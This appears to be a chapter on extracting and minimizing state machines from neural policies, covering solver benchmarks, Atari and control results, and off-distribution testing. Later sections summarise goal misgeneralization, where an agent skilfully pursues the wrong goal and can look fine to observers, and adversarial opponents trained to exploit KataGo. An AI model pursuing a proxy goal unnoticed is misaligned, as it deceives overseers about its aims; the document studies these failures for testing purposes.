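Researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to estimate how slow the best algorithm for a problem must be, because a proof of NP-completeness doesn't show this. ETH is about a problem called 3-SAT, whose input is a list of clauses that each join three conditions with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps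 in the worst case.

ETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent of the order of

n log log n / √(log n),

which grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. Both companies produced machine-checked proofs in the Lean language.

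This removes the support for some lower bounds on the time needed to find automata. For example, Lingg and colleagues translate a type of 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a search for an automaton with n + m states. If ETH were true, this translation would imply that finding a consistent automaton with k states takes time exponential in k in the worst case. Rahul Ilango's 2020 proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest circuit for a truth table with blanks also assumes ETH. Hirahara's later proof doesn't, so it still stands.

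The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) means that its consequences need another proof, not that they are false. NP-hardness results are unaffected because they don't depend on ETH.

The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow gives the example of the traveling salesman problem, which needs too many variables when translated into 3-SAT for the algorithm to help. State minimization probably has the same difficulty. A standard translation uses one variable for each pair of state and group, and one for each combination of an input symbol and two groups. For the Pong machine, with 383 states and 373 input symbols, testing whether ten groups are enough takes 3,830 + 37,300 = 41,130 variables.

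The algorithm isn't useful in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Prediction without a small machine

If small machines are hard to find, we could look instead for any program that predicts the policy's outputs, however large or unreadable. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that this is also hard in general. A fast method that could learn from random labeled examples to predict any moderately sized automaton, even slightly better than guessing, could break the RSA cryptosystem and factor certain large numbers. The result is conditional because nobody has proved that these tasks are hard. It applies only to ordinary computers, since a large quantum computer could do both tasks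 quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the result, because factoring methods that take less than exponential time have existed for decades. The result also assumes that the learner can't choose which inputs to test.

### What solvers manage in practice

Programs can still solve many real instances exactly. STAMINA, an older program, works much like the Paull–Unger method. BICA is based on a learning algorithm by Dana Angluin. MeMin translates the problem into satisfiability (SAT), the general form of 3-SAT, and very efficient SAT solvers exist.

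MeMin starts by looking for states that are all incompatible with one another, such as A, C and D in the robot's table. Their number is a lower limit on the size of the final machine. MeMin then uses a SAT solver to check whether a closed cover with that many groups exists. If not, MeMin adds one group at a time until a cover exists, and that number of groups is the minimum. Saarland University reports that MeMin was several orders of magnitude faster than BICA and the exact version of STAMINA on a number of hard benchmarks.

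Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines*, developed another exact SAT method and a faster approximate one. They tested both on standard circuit benchmarks and on controllers generated from logical specifications, with a limit of 30 minutes per instance. Only MeMin reached the limit, on ten instances, and the table covers the 634 that it finished.

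| Method | Average size compared with original | Instances above the minimum | Median time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging identical states only | 0.94 | 275 | 0.14 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Fast approximate method | 0.83 | 84 | 0.17 ms | 21.9 ms |
| MeMin | 0.81 | 77 | 0.28 ms | 239.6 ms |
| New exact method | 0.77 | 0 | 0.18 ms | 347.7 ms |

The fast method looks for a state whose permitted behavior is a special case of another's and uses the more restricted state for both. It found a machine of minimum size in 550 of the 634 instances, or about 87 percent, which is much better than one might expect from the worst-case theory. But about half the machines were already minimal, which makes every method look better.

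MeMin is an exact solver, but it returned machines larger than the minimum in 77 instances because its input format can't express every set of permitted outputs. For those instances, Renkin and colleagues had to choose one part of the set and discard the rest before running MeMin, so it found the smallest machine for a more restricted problem. An extraction program that fills some blanks with a default before minimizing could also produce a machine larger than necessary, and the solver would still report it as optimal.

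Exact minimization is therefore worth trying on an extracted table. But a few instances take the new exact method far longer than the rest, and its mean time is almost 2,000 times its median. None of the benchmarks came from a trained policy, and a table that is almost entirely blank could be harder. It may have few incompatible states, which would weaken the lower limit on the model's size and leave many ways of grouping states to check.

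### Many machines of the same size

An exact solver guarantees that no consistent machine is smaller than the one it returns, but there may be others of the same size. In the lamp example, a solver could return any of the five groupings, which do not all give the same prediction for what the robot does at lamp 34 after sign 1. As with merging programs, which one it returns depends on details such as the order in which the solver tries its variables. A new version of the solver could therefore change the prediction without any new data about the robot.

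We can use an exact solver to check for this kind of disagreement. Suppose it finds that the robot's smallest machine has three states. To check (B,x), we add a new state with the action "stop" and no other entries, make it the next state for that cell, and run the solver again. We then do the same with "go". Three states are enough both times, so this check finds the tie between the AB and BC machines. If three states had been enough only with "stop", every three-state machine that fills this cell would have the robot stop there, although the real policy could still do something else.

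Each check requires solving another NP-complete problem, so checking is practical for a few important cells but probably not for all of the more than 100,000 blanks in a Pong table.

Comparing two finished machines is much easier. *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete* (Martens, 2023) notes that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest input sequence on which they differ. For the two three-state robot machines, that sequence is a clear path followed by an obstacle. The smallest automaton that describes a difference between the two might be a more readable explanation, but Martens proves that finding it is NP-complete. An analyst needs only a single sequence, though, to see where two equally small models disagree.

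## What minimization did to the Atari and control models

Koul and colleagues published the size and score of their Atari machines before and after minimization. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) later did the same for newly trained networks in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. Minimization left the Atari scores unchanged in both papers, but the papers give opposite accounts of how a network plays Pong. Minimization lowered the score on two of three control tasks.

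### Pong in three states

Koul and colleagues trained a Pong network that scores 21, the highest possible score. They extracted four machines from it, using memory and feature codes of different lengths.

| Code lengths (memory, features) | States before | Symbols before | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 100 | 380 | 374 | 4 | 12 |
| 64, 400 | 373 | 372 | 3 | 10 |
| 128, 100 | 383 | 373 | 3 | 12 |
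| 128, 400 | 379 | 371 | 3 | 11 |

Koul and colleagues first merged states by the Paull–Unger method, then merged any observation symbols with identical transitions. All four machines scored 21 both before and after this minimization.

The Pong machine with three states and ten symbols has one state for each action they allowed. Each symbol leads to the same state whatever the previous state, so they read the policy as rules that map the current observation to an action, "with no memory necessary". They compare it to Amnesia, an artificial task they designed so that the best policy needs only the current observation.

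This is a surprising way to play Pong because the network receives one frame at a time, and a single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction. A player who had to return unpredictable shots would need to remember at least the previous frame.

### Pong without the screen

Danesh and colleagues found minimal machines hard to interpret, because frames that a person would consider unrelated often lead to the same state. So they started from the unminimized machine and simplified only the drawing. For example, they replaced a long run of states without branches with a single arrow. The states that remain in the drawing are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

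In a Pong machine with 384 states and 369 symbols, only one decision point remained. The machine reaches it once per round and then enters one of three loops. The frames that lead to different loops are almost identical. An attention tool, which highlights the pixels that most affect the choice, marked the ball and the paddle tips. Danesh and colleagues traced the difference to the ball's starting position, which changes very slightly between odd and even rounds.

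To find out whether the choice mattered, they used a procedure they call functional pruning. It removes one branch of a decision point at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the machine down the most used branch instead. It then runs the altered machine and restores the branch only if the score drops by more than a set tolerance.

In Pong, the machine still scored 21 after every branch but one was removed, which left a fixed sequence of actions that does not depend on the screen. The same happened in all seven Atari games studied. One Ms. Pac-Man machine scored 3,060 with its 34 decision points and 3,080 after all of them were removed. Networks trained with a newer algorithm, R2D2, scored higher in most of the games but much lower in Bowling, and pruning reduced these to fixed sequences as well.

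Pruning can change what the machine does, so these results show what is needed to achieve the score but don't show what the network uses. Danesh and colleagues compare the Pong policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver uses the temperature, even though always taking the same route would be just as good.

The games also made a fixed sequence easy to find. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that the Atari emulator is deterministic in almost all games, and that earlier agents had reached top scores by memorizing actions and ignoring the screen. To catch such agents, it recommends "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. Danesh and colleagues reply that a fixed solution could exist without a network learning it, and most of their networks did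 branch on observations before pruning. That seems right, but it also means we can't tell from the pruned machine what the network would do if the ball started somewhere new.

### Why both descriptions fit the recordings

According to one paper, the Pong policy doesn't need memory, and according to the other, it doesn't need observations. The machines come from separate training runs, so the networks themselves might differ. But the published counts suggest that both descriptions could fit the same recording, an inference that neither paper makes.

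Suppose a paddle repeats a loop of six steps and observes a different symbol at each one.

| State (action) | Observation | Next state (action) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (up) | a | 2 (up) |
| 2 (up) | b | 3 (down) |
| 3 (down) | c | 4 (up) |
| 4 (up) | d | 5 (down) |
| 5 (down) | e | 6 (down) |
| 6 (down) | f | 1 (up) |

We can predict the next action either from the state alone, by counting steps, or from the observation alone, and the recording gives us no reason to prefer one over the other.

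In the full transition table, 30 of the 36 cells are blank. No two states have an entry in the same column, so states with the same action never conflict, and a minimizer can merge all of them.

| State | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Down | – | Down | – | – |
| Down | – | – | Up | – | Down | Up |

Each observation now leads to only one state, so the machine appears not to use memory. It would appear this way even if the policy ignored the screen and only counted steps.

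One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines, with 383 states, 369 symbols and no decision points, comes very close to this example. If each state occurred with just one symbol, the recording contains 383 transitions, and at least 355 of the symbols occurred in only one state. Koul and colleagues don't report decision points, but their counts of 373 states and 372 symbols suggest much the same pattern.

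When every symbol occurs in only one state, the smallest machine has exactly one state per action, whatever the policy. Pong has three actions, and three of the four minimal machines have three states.

The number of symbols that survived minimization is another clue. If a table is complete and the policy needs no memory, all symbols that lead to the same action have identical columns and merge into one. Amnesia fits this pattern, with four actions and four symbols in its minimal machine. By the same rule, Pong should have at most three symbols, but it kept 10 to 12.

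Blanks in the transition tables would explain the extra symbols. In the paddle's merged table, columns b and d are identical, and so are c and f. Columns a and c both lead to "up", but they differ because their entries are in different rows, so four symbols remain for two actions. The minimal Pong tables probably still had blanks too. If so, the claim that each symbol leads to the same state from every state relies partly on transitions nobody had observed. Koul and colleagues' conference poster includes a sketch of a transition table, and every cell shown has an entry.

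### Decision points that minimization created

Danesh and colleagues also minimized their own machines, which makes it possible to count decision points before and after.

| Game | States before | Decision points before | Decision points after pruning | States after minimization | Decision points after minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (shorter codes) | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pong (longer codes) | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
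| Boxing (shorter codes) | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Boxing (longer codes) | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Bowling (longer codes) | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Breakout (longer codes) | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Space Invaders (shorter codes) | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Their explanation is that minimization merges decision points with unrelated states. That can't fully explain the result for Boxing, which had no decision points to merge.

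Minimization can raise the number of decision points from 0 to 19 only if the table has blanks. In a complete table where no state's next state depends on the observation, each group of equivalent states also has only one next group. In a table with blanks, one state may have an entry for one symbol while another has an entry for a different symbol. Merging them produces a state with both entries, and its next state then appears to depend on the observation. A reader of the minimal Boxing machine would conclude that the agent responds to the screen at every step, even though the recording contains no case of one memory state responding differently to two observations.

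A comparison of two Bowling models shows the same effect. Koul and colleagues' one-column table had no blanks, and minimizing it from 26 states to 24 created no decision points. In the later version, another network that also scored 60 produced 552 symbols. Its minimal machine has 12 symbols and three decision points, and a reader could not tell from it that a fixed sequence would score just as well.

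### Scores on tasks that vary

An unchanged score in a deterministic game is weak evidence that the minimizer filled in the missing transitions correctly, because the machine never uses them if the evaluation repeats the recorded game.

The control tasks are a better test because each episode starts or unfolds a little differently. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm up to a target height and loses a point for every step it takes. In Lunar Lander, it fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)* (2018), an index page that reproduces the README for Koul and colleagues' code, adds results for these tasks and for the Atari game Chopper Command, shown in the last four rows below. The other rows come from Danesh and colleagues.

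| Task | Code lengths (memory, features) | States before | States after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 32, 32 | 1,426 | 41 | 180.4 | 165 |
| Lunar Lander | 32, 64 | 1,389 | 19 | 204.9 | 147 |
| Acrobot | 4, 4 | 12 | 3 | −77.1 | −80 |
| Acrobot | 8, 8 | 42 | 3 | −77.1 | −86 |
| CartPole | 4, 4 | 7 | 3 | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole | 8, 8 | 8 | 3 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 128, 64 | 1,502 | 52 | 198 | 115 |
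| Acrobot | 64, 64 | 769 | 11 | −73.95 | −89.4 |
| CartPole | 64, 64 | 27 | 4 | 500 | 500 |
| Chopper Command | 64, 100 | 3,710 | 38 | 4,000 | 1,890 |

CartPole's score can't go above 500, and a simple rule based mostly on the pole's velocity is enough to reach it, so a machine can probably get many unfamiliar cells wrong without lowering its score. Mistakes lower the score more in Lunar Lander. Minimization is supposed to preserve behavior, but it reduced the Lunar Lander scores to 165 and 147, while functional pruning, which deliberately changes behavior, reduced them only to 172.2 and 197.3.

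### What could have lowered the scores

Wrongly filled blanks are a plausible cause. Lunar Lander's larger table has 1,389 rows and 1,437 columns, or almost two million cells, and a new landing can easily pair a memory code and an observation that both appeared in the rollouts but never together. The merged machine then follows an entry that came from a different state.

One wrong entry can also have lasting effects, because the next state depends on it. Something similar happens in the networks themselves. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He et al., 2025) found that unfamiliar situations can contaminate an agent's memory and disturb its actions long afterwards.

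But there are at least four other explanations, and the published scores don't separate them:

- Noise. Episodes differ, so two evaluations of the same machine would give somewhat different averages. The README warns that "Results may slightly vary".
- Unseen symbols. A new observation can produce a feature code that has no column in the table, and the program has to do something with it.
- A different program producing each score. The score before minimization may come from running the modified network, which computes a next code for any input, while the minimal machine has only the table. The drop would then include the cost of replacing the network, and merging might account for little of it.
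- Errors in merging. If the minimizer combined states or symbols that conflict, the machine would be wrong even on recorded sequences.

Noise could account for a drop of three points in Acrobot, but probably not for the whole pattern. All six Lunar Lander and Acrobot comparisons showed a drop. If rises and drops were equally likely, the probability of six drops would be 1/2⁶, or about 1.6 percent. This figure is rough because the comparisons may not be fully independent.

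Chopper Command is the strangest case. If it ran deterministically like the other Atari games, the evaluation should have repeated the recording and the score should have stayed at 4,000. Either the evaluation games differed from the recorded ones, or something other than blanks lowered the score. By the end of the whole process, the score was less than half of the original network's 5,300.

The code's documentation doesn't resolve this. The README has one command to extract and minimize a machine, with an option to evaluate it, but gives no rule for a blank cell or an unseen symbol. Ecosyste.ms (2020) describes the code released with Danesh and colleagues' paper as the source for their attention method, which doesn't involve filling blanks.

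Replaying the recorded rollouts through the minimal machine would expose errors in merging, since the machine should reproduce every recorded action. Logging each time an evaluation episode used an inherited entry or an unseen symbol would show whether the bad episodes were the ones that went beyond the recorded data.

Recording more episodes may not help much in games that vary. When Danesh and colleagues tried randomized versions of the Atari games, episodes shared some states, but most states in each episode were new. They suggest that their discretization method may be inadequate, or that the networks store many nearly fixed action patterns and match each new observation to the closest one. If the second explanation is right, a table of memory codes would keep gaining rows, each almost entirely blank.

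### A mistake that minimization preserved

The modified Breakout network failed to press the fire button after the first board even before anyone built a table, so minimization didn't cause every loss.

The scores fit a game that stalls at about that point. Breakout has six rows of 18 bricks, and the bricks are worth 1 point in two rows, 4 in two rows and 7 in the other two, so the first board is worth 432 points. The four modified networks scored between 377 and 423. The original network scored 773, which must include much of a second board.

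The minimal machines have exactly the same scores as the machines they came from, so comparing only those scores would not show that a machine gets stuck after the first board. Finding that problem requires a comparison with the original network.

The recording settings may have contributed. According to the README, most experiments limited data generation to 100 steps. If that limit applied to each run used to train the autoencoders, no run could have cleared a board of 108 bricks, so the autoencoders would have had no examples of what follows a cleared board. Danesh and colleagues' main Breakout network scored 404, so its recordings probably don't include a second board either.

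### Which conclusions hold up

Danesh and colleagues criticize minimal machines but still defend them as a way to determine global properties, such as whether a policy uses memory or observations at all. Because of the blanks, some of these properties are much safer to infer than others.

The one-column tables for Koul and colleagues' Freeway and Bowling agents had no blanks to fill, so the safest conclusion is that these agents ignored the screen in the recorded games. The Freeway agent always moves up, which can be seen in the recording without extracting a machine.

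Pong needs no memory only in the sense that a machine without memory can reproduce the recorded games. The network itself may still use memory. *Memory Lens* (2016), which studied policies for 49 Atari games, measures memory in a similar sense. It defines an agent's memory capacity as the minimum needed to reproduce its policy, and estimates memory use from observed behavior alone.

Evidence that memory does matter is stronger, because it can come from conflicting entries. Breakout and Space Invaders each have four actions, but Koul and colleagues' smallest machines for them have between 6 and 12 states. If states with the same action never conflicted, four states would be enough. So some pairs of memory states with the same action must have later led to different actions after the same observations, and no way of filling in the blanks can remove that difference. This assumes that the minimizer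 found the smallest machine, since a program that missed some possible merges would also return extra states.

By the same test, the four-state Pong machine shows some use of memory, although the three-state machines came from the same network. Finer or coarser codes could explain the difference. Boxing fails the test because its minimal machines in that paper have 13 or 14 states, fewer than the game's 18 actions. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Boxing policy uses both memory and observations, but the later Boxing machines had no decision points even before minimization, which casts doubt on the claim about observations.

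Claims that a policy uses observations are also more reliable when they come from the unminimized machine. In that machine, a decision point means that the same memory state actually led to different states after different observations. Pruning can then test whether the difference affects the score. In Acrobot, pruning left two decision points, and Danesh and colleagues could describe the strategy in ordinary terms. The agent pushes one way until the lower link can't swing any higher, then pushes the other way to build momentum. They had tried and failed to get a clear description from the minimal machine.

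In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points from one machine and 19 of 249 from the other. Distance to the ground was usually the most important feature at the decision points examined. At the first decision point, however, the agent chose a thruster based on its horizontal and vertical speed.

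## Testing extracted models where the agent was not observed

Minimizing the control models lowered several of their scores, but a score can't show which predictions were wrong. A more direct test is to run the policy in situations the rollouts didn't cover and compare its actions with the model's predictions. This can show where the policy acts badly and, separately, where the extracted model mispredicts what the policy does.

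### Bad behavior and bad predictions

Suppose the robot meets an obstacle after a stretch of clear path, which is the situation (B,x) that its rollouts missed. There are four possible results.

| | Model predicts "stop" | Model predicts "go" |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot stops** | Good behavior, correct prediction | Good behavior, wrong prediction |
| **Robot drives on** | Bad behavior, wrong prediction | Bad behavior, correct prediction |

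A model that correctly predicts a collision lets engineers fix the policy before anyone gets hurt. The worst result is that the model predicts a stop but the robot drives on, since people may have relied on that prediction.

To test both the extracted model and the policy, the tester has to record the model's prediction, the policy's action and whether that action was acceptable. Counting disagreements between the prediction and the action tests only the model, so the tester also needs a measure of the policy's behavior, such as the number of collisions, which can't test the model by itself. Researchers have studied how policies behave in new situations much more than how well extracted models predict that behavior.

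### Splitting the fidelity figure

The tester should choose all the new situations before looking at the model's predictions. Otherwise the tester can easily favor situations where the model does well, even unintentionally. For the robot, the set might be 200 runs in which an obstacle appears at a random step between 1 and 20.

The tester then runs the policy, gives the model the same observations, and compares the two actions that follow each one. Each comparison belongs to one of three groups:

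- The rollouts supplied the table entry that the model used.
- The cell was blank, and the minimizer filled it.
- The memory or the observation was new, so the table had no cell for it.

Sorting the comparisons requires the table from before minimization, because a merged table doesn't mark which entries came from other states.

If a model has 99 percent fidelity on visited cells and 50 percent on unvisited ones, its overall fidelity depends on how often the unvisited cells occur.

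| Steps on unvisited cells | Calculation | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.50 | 94.1% |
| 40% | 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.50 | 79.4% |

The model is the same in every row. If the robot has only two actions, the model does no better than a coin flip on unvisited cells. Someone who reads only "98.5 percent" would not know this, and might use the model in a rearranged warehouse where 40 percent of steps are on unvisited cells.

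Ordinary runs contain too few steps on unvisited cells to measure the figure for those cells well. If 1 percent of 10,000 steps are on such cells, the tester has 100 comparisons. Even if they are independent, a result of 50 percent is compatible with a true value from about 40 to 60 percent. A better method is to choose test situations that reach many unvisited cells, then weight the figures for visited and unvisited cells by how often each kind comes up in normal use.

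Fidelity also needs a baseline. If the robot chooses "go" on 95 percent of steps, a model that always predicts "go" has 95 percent fidelity. Reporting fidelity separately for the steps where the robot stopped would show that the model gets all of them wrong.

One wrong transition can make later predictions wrong, even those from visited cells. If the states are memory codes, the tester can reset the model to the policy's actual code before each step, which tests each cell separately. A second run without resets shows how far one mistake spreads.

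### States that a trained agent never visits

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a useful way to choose test situations by dividing an agent's possible states into three groups. On-policy states are the ones the agent reaches by following its own policy from its usual start. Off-policy states are ones it could reach from that start only by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid, but no actions lead to them from the usual start. They can still occur from a different start, such as a game that begins with one enemy missing.

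Normal rollouts contain only on-policy states, and usually not all of them. To produce off-policy states, Witty and colleagues had the agent take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game, or take over a game from a human or another trained agent. To produce unreachable states, they rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so they could change its starting position. The player in Amidar walks along the lines of a grid, earns points for each new segment, and avoids five enemies.

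The trained agents did very badly in some of the changed games. In one, the experimenters filled in a single segment before the game began. The agent had slightly less to do, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. When they filled in several segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often didn't complete any segments. The network also overestimated its future reward in off-policy and unreachable states.

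Agents trained with segments filled in earned 77 percent of the normal reward, and agents trained with a moved start earned 90 percent, so these situations were not too hard to learn. But an agent trained without enemies earned only 14 percent, so a low score in the test that removes enemies is weaker evidence of poor generalization.

Nobody extracted a state machine from these agents, but one could fail because normal games would contain few examples of the agent standing still. A machine that merges the recorded states would probably predict that the agent keeps playing.

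Witty and colleagues also compared the values in the network's last layer with those from training. The changed games in which the agent did worst were far from anything in the training data. A similar check could catch unfamiliar memory vectors that the encoder has given an existing code. If a new vector is far from every recorded vector with the same code, the tester should probably count the situation as unvisited. This check would miss cases where the network itself treats two different situations alike.

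More varied training helped. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much in all the changed games and in games they took over from humans. *Explore-Go* (2024) gives a reason to expect this. A policy that learns good actions in more of the reachable states is less likely to rely on a coincidence of training, such as a background color that always appears with the same correct action.

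The Amidar results are from 2018 and cover one game and one type of network, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. Taking over games and changing how they start are still good ways to produce test situations.

### When two goals fit the same rollouts

An agent can also act competently outside its training situations but pursue the wrong goal, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) calls goal misgeneralization. This can happen when a feature of the environment predicts reward in training but not elsewhere.

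Their best-known example is the platform game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end.

The training rollouts don't show whether the agent is trying to get the coin or reach the end of the level, because both goals lead to the same actions. A model extracted from those rollouts therefore leaves out the situations where the two goals would lead to different actions. Someone who labels one of its states "heading for the coin" implicitly assumes what the agent would do in those situations. Running the agent on one level with the coin in the middle would test that assumption. Running it on more levels of the same kind would not, because both goals would again lead to the same actions.

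*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, where the policy acts incompetently, as the Amidar agents did when they stood still. The difference affects testing because incompetence is usually obvious to anyone watching, while an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can look fine to someone who doesn't know the intended one. Improving the agent's abilities may also make the second problem worse. If the agent plans with a model of its environment, a more accurate model could help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

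According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization requires either training that isn't varied enough or a proxy that matches the goal in training but differs from it later. An extracted table can help a tester find such proxies. The tester can list the features that always occurred together in the rollouts, as obstacles and people did for the delivery robot, and set up situations with one but not the other.

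*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this distinction. It studies agents that set their own targets, and argues that judging more accurately which targets are reachable reduces both kinds of failure.

### Opponents that search for weaknesses

A fixed set of situations can easily miss a rare failure, but in a game, an opponent can look for failures deliberately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, a Go program that learns mostly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Their opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

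The strongest opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This opponent was trained with less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it into positions that seldom arise when KataGo plays itself.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses: the hand-made ring positions that KataGo's developers had already added to its training, nine rounds of alternating attack and defense, and a network with a different architecture, the vision transformer. They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The first two rows below come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

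| Go program | Opponent | Visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with a fix for an earlier trick | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo without that fix | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| With hand-made positions, December 2023 | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| With hand-made positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defense | Opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
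| After nine rounds of defense | Separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defense | Separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses worked against attacks that the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier opponents. More search also helped a lot against one of the new opponents. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every defended program, usually another version of the ring.

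The same problem can affect tests of extracted models. If someone corrects the cells that the model got wrong in a test and repeats the test, the model will pass. That pass is little evidence about the remaining blanks, so each round of corrections needs new test situations.

The win rates apply to older networks, and KataGo's training site announced a new large network in April 2026. The attacks show failures of the policy, not of an extracted model, because nobody in these studies tried to predict KataGo's moves with a smaller machine.

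*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for settings in which an agent does badly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks that have learned a board game from sequences of moves. Its attacker plays only legal moves. One version picks the move after which the network is most likely to reply with an illegal one. Another picks the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which leads the network into unfamiliar positions.

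A tester could adapt the second idea by choosing observations that steer the policy toward blank cells. This search can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is, so its results should stay separate from the fidelity figures for the fixed set.

### When the simplified version and the network diverge

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest direct evidence about extracted models. It compares a trained network with a partly simplified version of the same network, running both on the same familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

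Their first task was matching brackets. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets whose partners were at least 10 positions back. Their predictions were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75 percent accurate on a test set with deeper nesting.

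Friedman and colleagues simplified the network's second attention layer, which determines which earlier bracket the network uses for its prediction. They did this in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the main directions in which the layer's vectors varied across 1,000 training sequences.
- **Clustering.** They replaced each vector with the nearest of a limited number of cluster centers, as many researchers have done to extract rules from recurrent networks.
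- **One-hot attention.** They put all the attention on the bracket with the highest score. This doesn't require any sample data.

With only four dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100 percent of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. A version simplified by clustering also matched the original less well on unfamiliar data. Relying on either simplified version would have led someone to underestimate the network.

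The errors suggest that the simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail. The coarse information was enough for familiar sequences, but at depths 11 and 12, an eight-dimensional version made mistakes that the original didn't.

One-hot attention had the opposite problem on deeply nested sequences, where it matched brackets slightly more accurately than the original network. The simplified version therefore failed to predict the network in some cases that the network got wrong.

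Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention head (a component that looks up earlier text) at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. In the most extreme case, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on those words to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. These figures include only characters that the original network predicted correctly.

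That is a large effect for a change to one of 16 heads. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which depend more on nearby text. No gap was visible on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code has other clues about which bracket comes next.

These networks were small, they predicted text instead of choosing actions, and the simplified versions weren't state machines. We therefore can't use the sizes of these gaps to estimate the gaps for a robot. But the experiments show that a simplified version can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still mispredict it on new ones, in either direction.

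### State machines for language-model agents

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) extracts state machines from logs of language-model agents that fix code, browse the web or handle customer requests. It turns each message into a symbol, such as the name of the tool the agent used, and merges all points in the logs that follow the same symbol into one state, so a state means something like "the last step was an edit". Across 12 datasets, the machines have 7 to 43 states.

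Cho and colleagues build each machine from 80 percent of the runs and replay the rest through it. They measure replay fitness, the share of a run's steps for which the machine has a transition. Average fitness is at least 0.997 on every dataset, so new runs of the same kind very rarely reach a missing transition.

But a machine can have high replay fitness without being faithful to the agent, because most states have several exits and a step counts as a success if it matches any of them. A one-state machine that allows every step also scores 1.000, and EDSM produced such a machine when it learned from only positive examples. Cho and colleagues gave a language model the machine's transition probabilities and had it predict the next step. Its first guess was right 100 percent of the time on one dataset but only 45.6 percent of the time on telecom support, although the telecom machine's fitness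 was 1.000.

The machines are still much more selective than one that allows everything. They rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of shuffled runs. They also replayed new runs whose full sequence of steps had never occurred in the training data, because replay requires only that each pair of neighboring steps has occurred there.

Fitness falls as the test runs become less like the recorded ones.

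| Test runs | Replay fitness |
|---|---|
| New runs from the same dataset | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Same customer-service tasks, different language model | 0.962 to 0.990 |
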